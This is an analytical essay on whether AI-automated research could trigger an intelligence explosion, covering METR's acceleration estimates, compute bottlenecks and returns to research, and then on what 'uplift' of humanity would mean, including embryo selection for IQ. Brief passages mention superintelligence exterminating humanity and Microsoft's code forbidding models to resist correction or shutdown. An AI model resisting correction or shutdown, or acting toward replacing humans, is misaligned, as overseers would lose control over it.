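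Progress has sped up before without an intelligence explosion. The research group Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time that companies developed reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR's comparison period starts at almost the same date, so its figure of 1.9 comes on top of that earlier acceleration. Another new training method could still explain part of that figure, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

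If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, roughly ten times according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on the quality of its methods and the amount of training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two and a half to three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widens this to two to three times, since AI may not have caused all of the speed-up. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, research labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra's final estimate is higher because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

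Others disagree about this figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that making researchers about five times as fast would double overall progress, and that a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, implies they would need to be about eight times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take a roughly fortyfold gain, about ten times what it was then observing. According to Cotra, its staff now informally report a twelvefold gain, which would be far too little to explain a doubling if the fortyfold estimate were right.

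Anthropic's public position has changed too. In August it announced that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the company called it plausible that it had already passed a factor of 2. In November Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress twice as fast as before and a plausible link to automation. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

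### Whether returns are above 1

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) discusses estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The estimates compare improvements in each field with the growth in its research labour, measured by the number of people who have published a paper in the field. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals are much wider (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only one of them lies entirely above 1.

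Chan and colleagues use the averages from these estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate what would follow full automation. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. The first takes four and a half months, the recent pace for training efficiency. Nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

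By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today, so a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

The result is very sensitive to r. If λ were 1.11 instead of 1.40, r would be about 1.1, and the same tenfold acceleration would take about 33 doublings over five years. With the original values, the equation reaches infinity less than two months after the nine doublings, so the tenfold figure comes from close to the point where the equation must fail.

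The historical estimates may be too high, because compute grew rapidly during the period they cover and some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on larger machines. But they may also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's main training run. They also measure the compute needed to train an AI system, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. Economists have tested these equations mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates a fast take-off would involve.

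Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole feedback loop instead. Raising a model's score on the Epoch index by one point takes about a 15 per cent gain in the efficiency of training methods. Historically, research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a 15 per cent gain in efficiency takes about 15 per cent more research effort. The loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI useful enough to supply that much more effort.

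Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised engineers' productivity by at most about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model that Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI brought no clear gain in productivity. The fourfold gain that staff reported would work out at 9 per cent per point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is rising. To meet the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to produce a ninefold gain. Anthropic's staff now report a twelvefold gain, but this is another informal guess and involves newer models, which presumably score more. Research effort also rises proportionally less than staff productivity, because compute makes up much of the effort.

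The clearest proof that returns are above 1 would be a company whose methods improved faster and faster while its human staff and compute stayed the same. No company is likely to hold both fixed, so researchers would have to estimate the effect from how much each company spends on people, on experiments and on running AI researchers, and from how fast its training methods are improving. Companies mostly keep these figures private.

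### Compute for experiments

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers with no spare chips could test few of them. Ho and Whitfill used data from AI companies and assumed that compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, so doubling the labour alone adds only a third as much as doubling both. Allowing for this lowered the effective value of r by a factor of about three, to below 1.

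Economists describe the problem with a formula in which the pace of research depends on compute K and labour L:

pace = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. When ρ is below zero, each is worth little without the other, so even unlimited labour can raise the pace only to a fixed limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives the example of ρ = −0.2, for which the limit is about 30 times the present pace. With equal weights, as in the formula above, it is exactly 2⁵, or 32. If ρ were −0.5 the limit would be 4, and if ρ were −1 it would be 2. A limit of 32 would allow the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate, but a limit of 2 or 4 would rule it out.

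Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two models and got conflicting answers. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

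More efficient methods do not remove that obstacle. Suppose an idea has to be tested at a tenth the size of the largest training run. A company that spends all its compute on such tests can run the same number each year however efficient its methods become, because efficiency gains also make a larger training run possible, and the tests must grow with it. The obstacle disappears if small tests predict what will work at large scale. Researchers can already make some of these predictions, and automated researchers might learn to make better ones.

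Another difficulty is that some discoveries help much only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training compute is plentiful but fairly small ones when it is not. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of the methods (A). If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing until training compute grows.

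How companies use their compute gives some indication of what they find valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. They also quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of research compute used to run AI for its own coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. METR saw no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

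A company could answer the question by randomly assigning different amounts of compute and research labour to similar teams and comparing how quickly their methods improved. This experiment would be expensive, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest that using AI labour would make it cheaper. If teams with ten times the labour and the same compute made little more progress, a software explosion would be very unlikely.

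### Tasks that resist automation

Thorstad's point that one slow component can hold back a whole process applies to the work left to people. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, each project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. With 95 per cent automated, it would finish twenty times as fast. This calculation assumes that tasks have to follow one another, and it leaves out that AI can also speed up the tasks people still do. But it shows how AI can take over a quarter of a company's research without greatly speeding it up.

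Anthropic thinks the main work left to people is judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. To test models' judgement, it collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed AI models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another model, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose moments when the researcher had room to improve, so the result shows that the models are getting better, but not that they have better judgement than researchers overall.

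In another Anthropic project, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and how to score the answers. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

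Anthropic argues that a shortage of good judgement would not stop the acceleration, because great ideas are rare in AI and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible for small improvements, but it doesn't show that they can continue indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause *growth spurts*, in which it rapidly improves the parts of the process it is good at until the other parts limit progress. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, for example, further work can at most double its speed on that chip.

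Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks, but they know of no data showing which tasks will remain difficult. A record of the work people at AI companies still do, and of how long AI systems wait for them, would provide such data. If the waiting time kept falling as projects became more ambitious, the fourth premise would hold.

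### Long training runs

Training a leading model takes about three months, which is longer than most of the efficiency doublings in the tenfold calculation. The first doubling takes four and a half months, the second about three and a half, the third about two and a half, and the ninth about two weeks.

If each doubling needed a new three-month training run, the acceleration would stop after the second doubling. Nine doublings would take about 29 months instead of 17, and progress would end up only one and a half times as fast as it is now, far short of ten times. Companies could avoid this if each run brought several doublings, or if shorter runs and post-training made up the difference.

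The generation times that Ord wants companies to report would show whether long training runs are a serious obstacle to a fast take-off. Long runs would no longer be one if a company began to produce markedly better models every few weeks without starting from scratch, but they would still limit the pace of progress if large advances kept arriving only with a new main run.

### Whether the gains go far enough

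A tenfold acceleration is not superintelligence. Nine doublings improve efficiency about 500-fold. Davidson and colleagues equate a thousandfold gain in effective compute with an advance like that from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so nine doublings are worth a little less than one such advance. Superintelligence would probably require the rapid progress to continue beyond that point. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

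Ord suggests that the gains might also be confined to work whose results a program can check. AI research suits training on such results because an AI system can change code, run it and see whether the change helps. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and costly experiment. Chan and colleagues also cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace, so AI will need other sources of data for subjects where answers are hard to check.

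Some evidence already suggests that progress is uneven. Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in four measures of AI ability and found it in three. The exception was WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on such conditions. METR's estimate for Anthropic likewise covers well-specified tasks.

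The best test would be a set of problems that AI companies had not trained their models to solve and whose answers no program could check, such as drawing the right conclusion from conflicting medical evidence. If scores on these problems accelerated along with scores in coding and mathematics, there would be good reason to expect an explosion in AI research to produce broad superintelligence. If they rose only at their old pace, the explosion might produce AI that was superhuman at programming and mathematics but ordinary at much else.

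### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI researchers are divided about an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from industry and non-profits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers from leading companies.

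The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. They found some by searching for papers on self-improvement and others through personal contacts and recommendations, which probably favoured people who already took the idea seriously. Someone can also call a risk urgent without thinking it likely. And the interviews took place before most of the automation that Anthropic has since reported.

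In a METR study of August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts concern different events, because AI could build its own successor without tripling the pace of progress if each successor were only slightly better.

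METR's findings at Anthropic made some forecasters expect faster progress. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026. Mowshowitz also thinks the measured acceleration is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and found that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. All these extrapolations assume that the bottlenecks will not start to matter as automation increases, which is the main point in dispute.

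Someone can find every step of the argument likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each of the six premises had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 per cent. But the premises are connected. An AI system with excellent judgement about which experiments to run would need less compute and leave fewer tasks to people, so evidence of such judgement should raise the estimate by more than it would if the premises were independent. A clear sign that compute was holding back Anthropic's automated researchers would lower the estimate just as sharply, because the software route requires all six premises to be true.

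## What it would mean to uplift the human species

A fast take-off would happen to machines. The hope that often accompanies it, that humanity would rise too, is much less well defined. Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, for example, defines the singularity as the arrival of AI with general human abilities "and the associated transformation of the human condition". The word "associated" joins two events without explaining how one would bring about the other, and a transformation could be for the worse. Uplift is a more particular idea, but writers on the singularity have never settled on a definition of it. The main sources suggest four conditions. An uplift of humanity is a lasting change in which:

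1. people's own capacities rise,
2. they rise well past the present human range,
3. this happens to the species at large and not only to a few people, and
4. the people who rise survive the change as themselves.

### A word from science fiction

H. G. Wells imagined a scientist turning animals into near-humans in *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), but the word "uplift" seems to have come from David Brin. SF Dictionary traces it to his novel *Sundiver* (1980) and defines it as "the making of a sentient species from a non-sentient one", especially by genetic engineering.

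In Brin's novels, a patron species raises a younger one to full intelligence, and the younger one serves it for a time in return. Humans appear to be the only species that reached the stars without a patron, and they have since raised chimpanzees and dolphins. The novels therefore contain both ways humanity could be uplifted, by itself or by something more intelligent. In *DAVID BRIN's worlds of UPLIFT*, Brin asks whether we would uplift ourselves as well as other animals, and mentions AI as another possible "wise partner" for humanity.

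Around 2006, the futurist George Dvorsky turned the fiction into an ethical argument in *All Together Now*. He held that people who could enhance themselves would have a duty to enhance apes, dolphins and elephants too. He defined uplift as giving animals greater capacities, especially intelligence, and distinguished *biological uplift*, which changes the animal itself, from *cultural uplift*, which changes only what it learns and its surroundings.

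Dvorsky's example of cultural uplift was a group of eight bonobos that the Great Ape Trust in Iowa moved into an 18-room house in 2005. The house had a kitchen, musical instruments and touch screens with more than 250 symbols, and one of the bonobos could answer questions at about the level of a three-year-old child. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf doubted that they would get much further, because bonobos had shown no grasp of syntax or abstract ideas such as the past and the future. If he was right, better surroundings had brought the bonobos closer to a limit that only changes to their brains could raise.

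Animals cannot agree to uplift, so Dvorsky inferred their consent from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. Dvorsky added that they should not know their species either, and argued that anyone who might turn out to be a chimpanzee would want uplift to be available. This argument is unnecessary for humans, who can answer for themselves, although some would refuse.

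People who test AI systems use "uplift" in an unrelated sense. In safety testing, it means the extra help an AI system gives someone, usually a novice attempting something dangerous. If 5 per cent of novices can complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, and 15 per cent can do it with the internet and an AI system, the uplift is ten percentage points. In studies of work, it means added productivity, such as the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff estimated for themselves. Both kinds of gain usually disappear when people stop using the system, so a report that a new model provides "significant uplift" is not evidence that the human species is being uplifted.

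### The Singularitarian Principles

The fullest early statement of the hope for humanity is Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), which he began in 1999 and last revised in April 2001. He defined a *Singularitarian* as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable and who works to bring it about, rather than merely expecting it to happen.

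Two of the principles concern what would happen to people. *Apotheosis*, literally becoming a god, is the prospect of "endless growth for every human being", in mind, intelligence and strength of personality, and of life that never has to end. *Globalism* requires a Singularitarian to seek a singularity that "happens to the human race", not a private one. Yudkowsky compared Singularitarians to libertarians, who advocate liberty for a whole society, whatever their motives. He imagined a woman who expects the first person uploaded to a computer to win everything, and who wants to be that person. She would be trying to bring about a singularity, he wrote, but as a "posthumanist", not a Singularitarian.

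Yudkowsky's definition of a Singularitarian includes Globalism but doesn't require the hope of Apotheosis. Globalism requires only a shared fate, so someone who believed that superintelligence would exterminate humanity could still accept Globalism, provided they expected to die with everyone else. Describing an uplift therefore takes both principles.

Yudkowsky also had a factual reason for expecting everyone to share the same fate. He thought the forces involved would be so powerful that differences between people would hardly matter, "like a tidal wave washing across a pond". This is plausible for a disaster or a superintelligence that nobody controls, but much less plausible for a technology that people distribute. An antibiotic works about equally well in rich and poor patients, but their access to it depends on where they live and what they can pay. Yudkowsky presented the argument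 as his own opinion and accepted that a Singularitarian might believe the first group to develop AI would "win all the marbles".

Yudkowsky wanted people who were already alive to benefit, which gave him a reason to hurry. He wrote that he wanted his four grandparents to live until the Apotheosis, and that 150,000 people died every day. At that rate, if an uplift would have saved everyone, each year of delay would mean about 55 million deaths. But haste could also raise the risk of extinction. With about eight billion people alive, a year's delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered that risk by about 0.7 percentage points. Yudkowsky thought that enforced delay would make things worse, because the work would move to rogue states or terrorists.

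He never promised that the Apotheosis would come. Superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of us, he wrote, in which case we would be "broken up into spare atoms". Even if every superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, he thought, creating one might still be a goal that everyone could share. He called this a "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and considered dying of old age more pointless than dying to create something better. So at the time, he could value superintelligence without an uplift. He later moved the essay to a part of his website for obsolete work, and in his debate with Christiano he treated human extinction as the disaster to avoid.

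### What the four conditions require

*Capacities* are what people are able to do and to withstand, so they include health and lifespan as well as intelligence and memory. When people's circumstances improve, they can often achieve more without becoming more capable themselves. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction when he wrote that greater-than-human intelligence had to involve better hardware, in a brain or a computer, and that a brilliant new personal philosophy would not count.

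Uplift should also be an improvement overall. Dvorsky warned that designers might produce "happy slaves", animals with special abilities for dangerous or demeaning work and no ability to mind it. A person who gained superhuman concentration but could no longer refuse an order would have lost the more important ability.

Life expectancy illustrates the difference between raising people within the present human range and extending that range. Suleyman (2025) noted in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that it had risen from 30 to 75 years over the past two and a half centuries. This happened largely because fewer people died young. The upper end of the range rose much less, since some people already lived past 90 in the eighteenth century and nobody is known to have lived past 122. Similarly, if everyone could reason as well as today's best scientists, the world would be very different, but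 nobody would have an ability that was new to humans.

There is no exact point at which capacities are "well past" the human range. A clear case would be a world where ordinary people could master a new science in a week and stay healthy until age 300. They would not have to be superintelligent, and machines might still be far more capable.

To judge whether the species has risen, it is better to look at the typical person and at those who have gained least than at the average. Suppose everyone lived to 75, and then one person in every hundred began living to 1,000. The average lifespan would rise by about nine years, to 84, although 99 people out of 100 had gained nothing. Dvorsky suggested uplifting a few animals first, partly so that they could say whether the change was desirable. A trial might be sensible for people too, and some writers have plans for who should go first, but the species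 would not have risen until most people had and the rest could if they wished.

The last condition rules out a treatment that destroys a person and leaves a more capable one in their place. Dvorsky conceded that an uplifted animal would be practically a new person, but thought it would keep a sense of self if it kept its memories, much as an adult does when looking back on childhood. Philosophers disagree about whether memory is enough for a person to survive such a change.

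Humanity can meet this condition without uplifting anyone now alive. Suppose parents chose genetic changes for their children, as they might on the biological route favoured by the philosopher David Pearce, and each generation surpassed the last. Every child would grow up as themselves, so nobody would have been replaced. The species would be uplifted, but too late to help Yudkowsky's grandparents.

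An uplift that meets all four conditions is not necessarily good. A government that forced enhancement on its citizens could meet them, and much more capable people could also be much more capable of cruelty. The word "uplift" does imply good intentions by whoever does the uplifting, according to a character in John Scalzi's novel *The Ghost Brigades* quoted in SF Dictionary.

### Uplift compared with an intelligence explosion

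In 1965, Good claimed that a superintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion. That claim is narrower than the hope of an uplift and differs from it in almost every respect.

| | A superintelligence followed by an intelligence explosion | An uplift of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The abilities of machines, above all at designing machines | The capacities of people, such as intelligence, health and length of life |
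| Cause | Each machine helps to design a more capable successor | Anything that changes people themselves, such as gene editing, brain implants or uploading, with or without AI |
| Speed | Progress speeds up sharply, but the whole process could take days or decades | Any speed, including several generations |
| For whom | Machines, and perhaps the people who control them | The human species at large |
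| What counts as success | Machines far more capable than the first superintelligence | Ordinary people well past the present human range who are still themselves |

Evidence for an intelligence explosion is seldom evidence for an uplift of humanity, and vice versa. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before bears on the explosion. Evidence for an uplift would be a trial in which healthy volunteers became more capable than anyone had ever been, followed by signs that the treatment was reaching ordinary people.

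Four imaginary futures show how the two can come apart:

- **An explosion without an uplift.** A superintelligent machine designs a better one, which designs a better one again. The machines run factories and laboratories, and people enjoy cheap goods and good medicine with the same brains and much the same lifespans as their grandparents.
- **An uplift without an explosion.** AI stalls at the level of a good research assistant. Over two centuries, geneticists and doctors raise each generation a little, until ordinary people can outthink anyone alive today and live to 200.
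- **Both.** After an explosion, superintelligent machines develop a safe way to enhance the brain, and nearly everyone chooses to use it.
- **Neither.** AI levels off at about human ability, and medicine adds a few healthy years to the average life.

An intelligence explosion could happen without an uplift, and an uplift without an explosion, so neither implies the other. That leaves open whether an explosion would make an uplift more likely. The two could also be a single process. In Yudkowsky's example, people use brain-computer interfaces to design better ones, which would be both an explosion and an uplift if they gave every version to everybody. Chalmers allowed that enhancing people might produce the first greater-than-human intelligence, or that machines might reach that level first and then enhance people because their designers had made them value doing so.

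### Four hard cases

**Doctors cure every disease, but minds stay the same.** Chalmers listed a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion. Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, predicted in November 2025 that "medical superintelligence" would arrive within a few years. He cited a Microsoft system that had diagnosed 85 per cent of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20 per cent at best for human doctors. Diagnosing a disease is a long way from curing it, but if cures followed, people would be about as healthy as the healthiest people are now, and would die of old age at ages that some people already reach. This would be one of the greatest benefits in history, but it would not be an uplift.

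The answer changes if ageing counts as a disease. People who could live for centuries would be well past the human range of lifespan, even if they were no more intelligent. We can reasonably call this an uplift in lifespan, as long as nobody takes it to include intelligence. A forecast of "uplift" is hard to test if it doesn't specify which capacities would increase.

**One person becomes an upload.** Suppose a woman's mind moves to a computer, where it runs a thousand times faster and is still hers. She is Yudkowsky's posthumanist. She has risen well past the human range, but she is only one person in eight billion, so humanity has not risen with her. It would begin to rise if she helped others follow.

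If she instead made twenty billion copies of herself, the typical mind in the world would be far beyond the present human range, but nobody else would have gained anything. So counting minds isn't enough to judge whether the species has been uplifted. We also have to ask what happened to all the other people and their children.

**Everyone has a brilliant AI adviser.** Suleyman expects everyone who wants one to have a cheap AI companion that helps them learn, get things done and feel supported. Such an adviser could let an ordinary person run a company, write a symphony or win a lawsuit. People have always extended their abilities with tools, and we still say that a mathematician who needs pencil and paper can do mathematics. If everyone always had such an adviser, it might seem pedantic to say that people themselves had not changed.

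Someone who wins at chess by playing a program's moves has not become good at chess. To judge whether a technology uplifts people, it is more useful to ask who does the thinking than to ask only whether they would keep the ability without the technology, since a brain implant could be removed too. An implant that enlarged a person's working memory might let them follow a proof that had always been beyond them, find a gap in it and use the idea elsewhere. If an adviser merely told them that the proof was correct, they still could not follow it. By this test, a world of brilliant advisers is not an uplift, though the line would blur if an adviser became so closely linked to the brain that nobody could say where the person's own reasoning stopped.

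An adviser could also teach, and teaching raises people's own capacities. This is Dvorsky's cultural uplift. It would probably bring many more people towards the top of the present range, but the bonobos suggest that it might not take them beyond it. Relying heavily on advisers might even lower people's capacities while letting them get more done. Similarly, in James Alan Gardner's novel *Ascending* (2001), quoted in SF Dictionary, aliens give other species advanced science, and those that have had it longest become the most decadent and "culturally sterile".

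If humans died out and machines inherited their values, humanity would have been replaced rather than uplifted, even if the machines loved music, pursued justice and looked after the museums. Some people would still consider this a good outcome. Chalmers thought that the moral argument could favour either enhancing humans or creating "an objectively better species", though human self-interest clearly favours enhancement.

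Under this definition, machines that replaced us would not be an uplift of the human species, because no humans would be left to become more capable. This holds even if the machines shared our values and were, in the way that matters, our children, who also replace their parents. Humans would also have no biological descendants if everyone had gradually moved to a computer and survived the move, but that would be an uplift. From outside, the two worlds might look exactly the same, with no living human bodies and a great many minds that love music. An observer could tell them apart only by knowing their histories.

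### Chalmers's four outcomes and humanist superintelligence

Chalmers saw four possible places for humans in a world with machines more intelligent than they are. He classified them by people's position relative to the machines, whereas uplift is measured against what humans are like now. The two comparisons can give different results. Microsoft's proposal for *humanist superintelligence*, meaning very advanced AI that always serves people and stays under their control, does not fit any of the four exactly.

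| Outcome | Relation between people and machines | Whether humanity rises |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | None, since there are no people | No |
| Isolation | They live apart, with little or no contact | Possibly, without the machines' help |
| Inferiority | They share a world in which people are the inferiors | Possibly, if people rise more slowly than machines |
| Integration | People become superintelligent themselves | Yes, if most people take part and survive the change |
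| Humanist superintelligence | Machines serve people and stay under human control | Not as part of the plan, though it could happen later |

Chalmers thought many people would dislike being isolated from the machines because it would mean turning away from progress elsewhere. He doubted that living as their inferiors would work, since the machines would think enormously faster than people. He also thought it would threaten the significance of human lives. Even if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, he would prefer to be their peer.

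That judgement helps to explain why he favoured integration, but people could be uplifted and still be inferior to machines. If human abilities rose tenfold on some scale while those of machines rose a millionfold, people would be far more capable than anyone now alive but much further behind the machines than before. This might satisfy someone who wants a longer and richer life than today's, but not someone who wants humans to go on making the important discoveries and decisions.

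Integration requires people to become superintelligent, which is well above the minimum for an uplift. But Chalmers wrote that "we" would become superintelligent systems without saying how many of us he meant, so integration could involve fewer people than an uplift of the species would. If only a thousand people integrated, the outcome for the billions who stayed as they were would be inferiority.

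Chalmers wanted to avoid human inferiority by raising people to the level of the machines. Suleyman instead wants to restrict what the machines can do, so that humanity stays "at the top of the food chain". He proposes systems that are "subordinate, controllable" and mostly built for particular fields, such as medicine or clean energy, with limits on how far they can act alone. He expects this to bring almost all the benefits of AI with less risk. A system that was superhuman only at medicine would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense.

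In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and will guide Microsoft's models from 2027. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that it ranks predictable safety and control above all-purpose superintelligence. The code forbids the models to resist correction or shutdown by authorised people, or to widen their own goals. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) liked the draft because, as he read it, Microsoft was refusing to treat AI as humanity's future peer. Chalmers hoped that people and machines would be peers, but he wanted people to become more capable so that they would deserve to be called peers.

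Suleyman writes that humanist superintelligence would make people smarter. His examples are better teaching, better medical care and help with everyday burdens. These would improve people's circumstances and perhaps bring more of them towards the top of the human range, but would not take anyone beyond it. The proposal does not rule out an uplift, since a controllable medical system could help researchers find safe enhancements if people asked it to.

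The larger difficulty is keeping humans at the top. Suleyman acknowledges a collective action problem, because developers who accept fewer limits might build more powerful systems sooner. If even one succeeded, people could end up inferior to its machine, whatever limits Microsoft placed on its own models.

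## How people could be raised, and how quickly

Most medicine brings people back towards what healthy people can already do, which falls short of an uplift. By late 2026 doctors could restore some lost abilities, but no technique had taken a healthy person's intelligence or lifespan beyond the existing human range. The case for each route to an uplift therefore rests on animal experiments, statistics and arguments about what should be possible.

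### Choosing and editing embryos

Doctors carrying out in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually create several embryos and transfer one. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a *polygenic score*, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents can then choose the embryo with the best score.

In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise intelligence. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated ten million couples and found that choosing the best of ten embryos raised a child's IQ by an average of 11.5 points over choosing at random. They assumed that genetic differences between siblings produce a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, and that the genetic score identifies the best embryo without error. On the same assumptions,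 choosing the best of a hundred would add about 18.8 points.

A short formula shows how much depends on the accuracy of the score:

gain = 15 × √(h/2) × z

The standard deviation of IQ in the population is 15 points, and h is the share of the variation in IQ that the score can predict. Siblings have half the genetic variance of the population, so h is divided by two. The last term, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the best of a group tends to exceed the average. It is 1.54 for ten embryos and 2.51 for a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5 points correspond to a score that predicts half the variation in IQ.

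Later writers put h lower. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, found that common genetic variants explain about a third of the variation, which limits the gain from ten embryos to about 9 points. The best score available in 2016 would have given about 3 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a within-family estimate of 14 per cent and gets about 6 points from ten embryos, even with the best possible score. Within-family estimates are usually lower because they leave out advantages that parents pass on through the home as well as through their genes.

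| Share of variation predicted (h) | Basis | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |
| 33% | All common variants | 9 points | 15 points |
| 14% | Differences within families | 6 points | 10 points |
| 3% | Best score in 2016 | 3 points | 5 points |

Few couples have ten embryos to choose from. A typical IVF cycle produces four or five, according to *Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk*. After Gwern accounted for embryos lost to freezing, failed implantation or miscarriage, the expected gain with the 2016 score fell to 0.39 points in one group of patients and 0.68 in another. Better scores would raise these figures, but each extra embryo adds less than the one before. *How to Make Superbabies* calculates a gain of 10.5 points from 100 embryos and only 11.5 from 200, and concludes that large gains will need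 a different technique.

Embryo selection is more useful for avoiding bad outcomes. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* estimates that choosing the top-scoring embryo would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. That would hardly be noticeable in most children, but it would reduce the share with an IQ below 70 by about a third. Companies already sell selection against disease. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* gives the example of type 2 diabetes, where choosing the best of five embryos cuts the lifetime risk from 30 to 20 per cent. Gwern dates the first birth after selection on several traits to mid-2020, so the oldest of these children are about six, and nobody can yet compare how they turn out as adults with how other people do.

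Much larger gains might come from *iterated embryo selection*, which Shulman first described in 2009. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. No child would be born until the last round. If each round took six months, twelve rounds would take six years, while twelve ordinary generations would take three centuries. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* puts the possible gain at several standard deviations of 15 IQ points each.

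In his 2014 book, Bostrom suggested that genetic methods might produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who had ever lived. If IQ followed a perfect bell curve, the highest score among a few billion people would be around 190, so the average would have to rise by about 90 points. But nobody knows whether the bell curve holds that far from the middle, or whether a brain with so many unusual genetic variants would be healthy.

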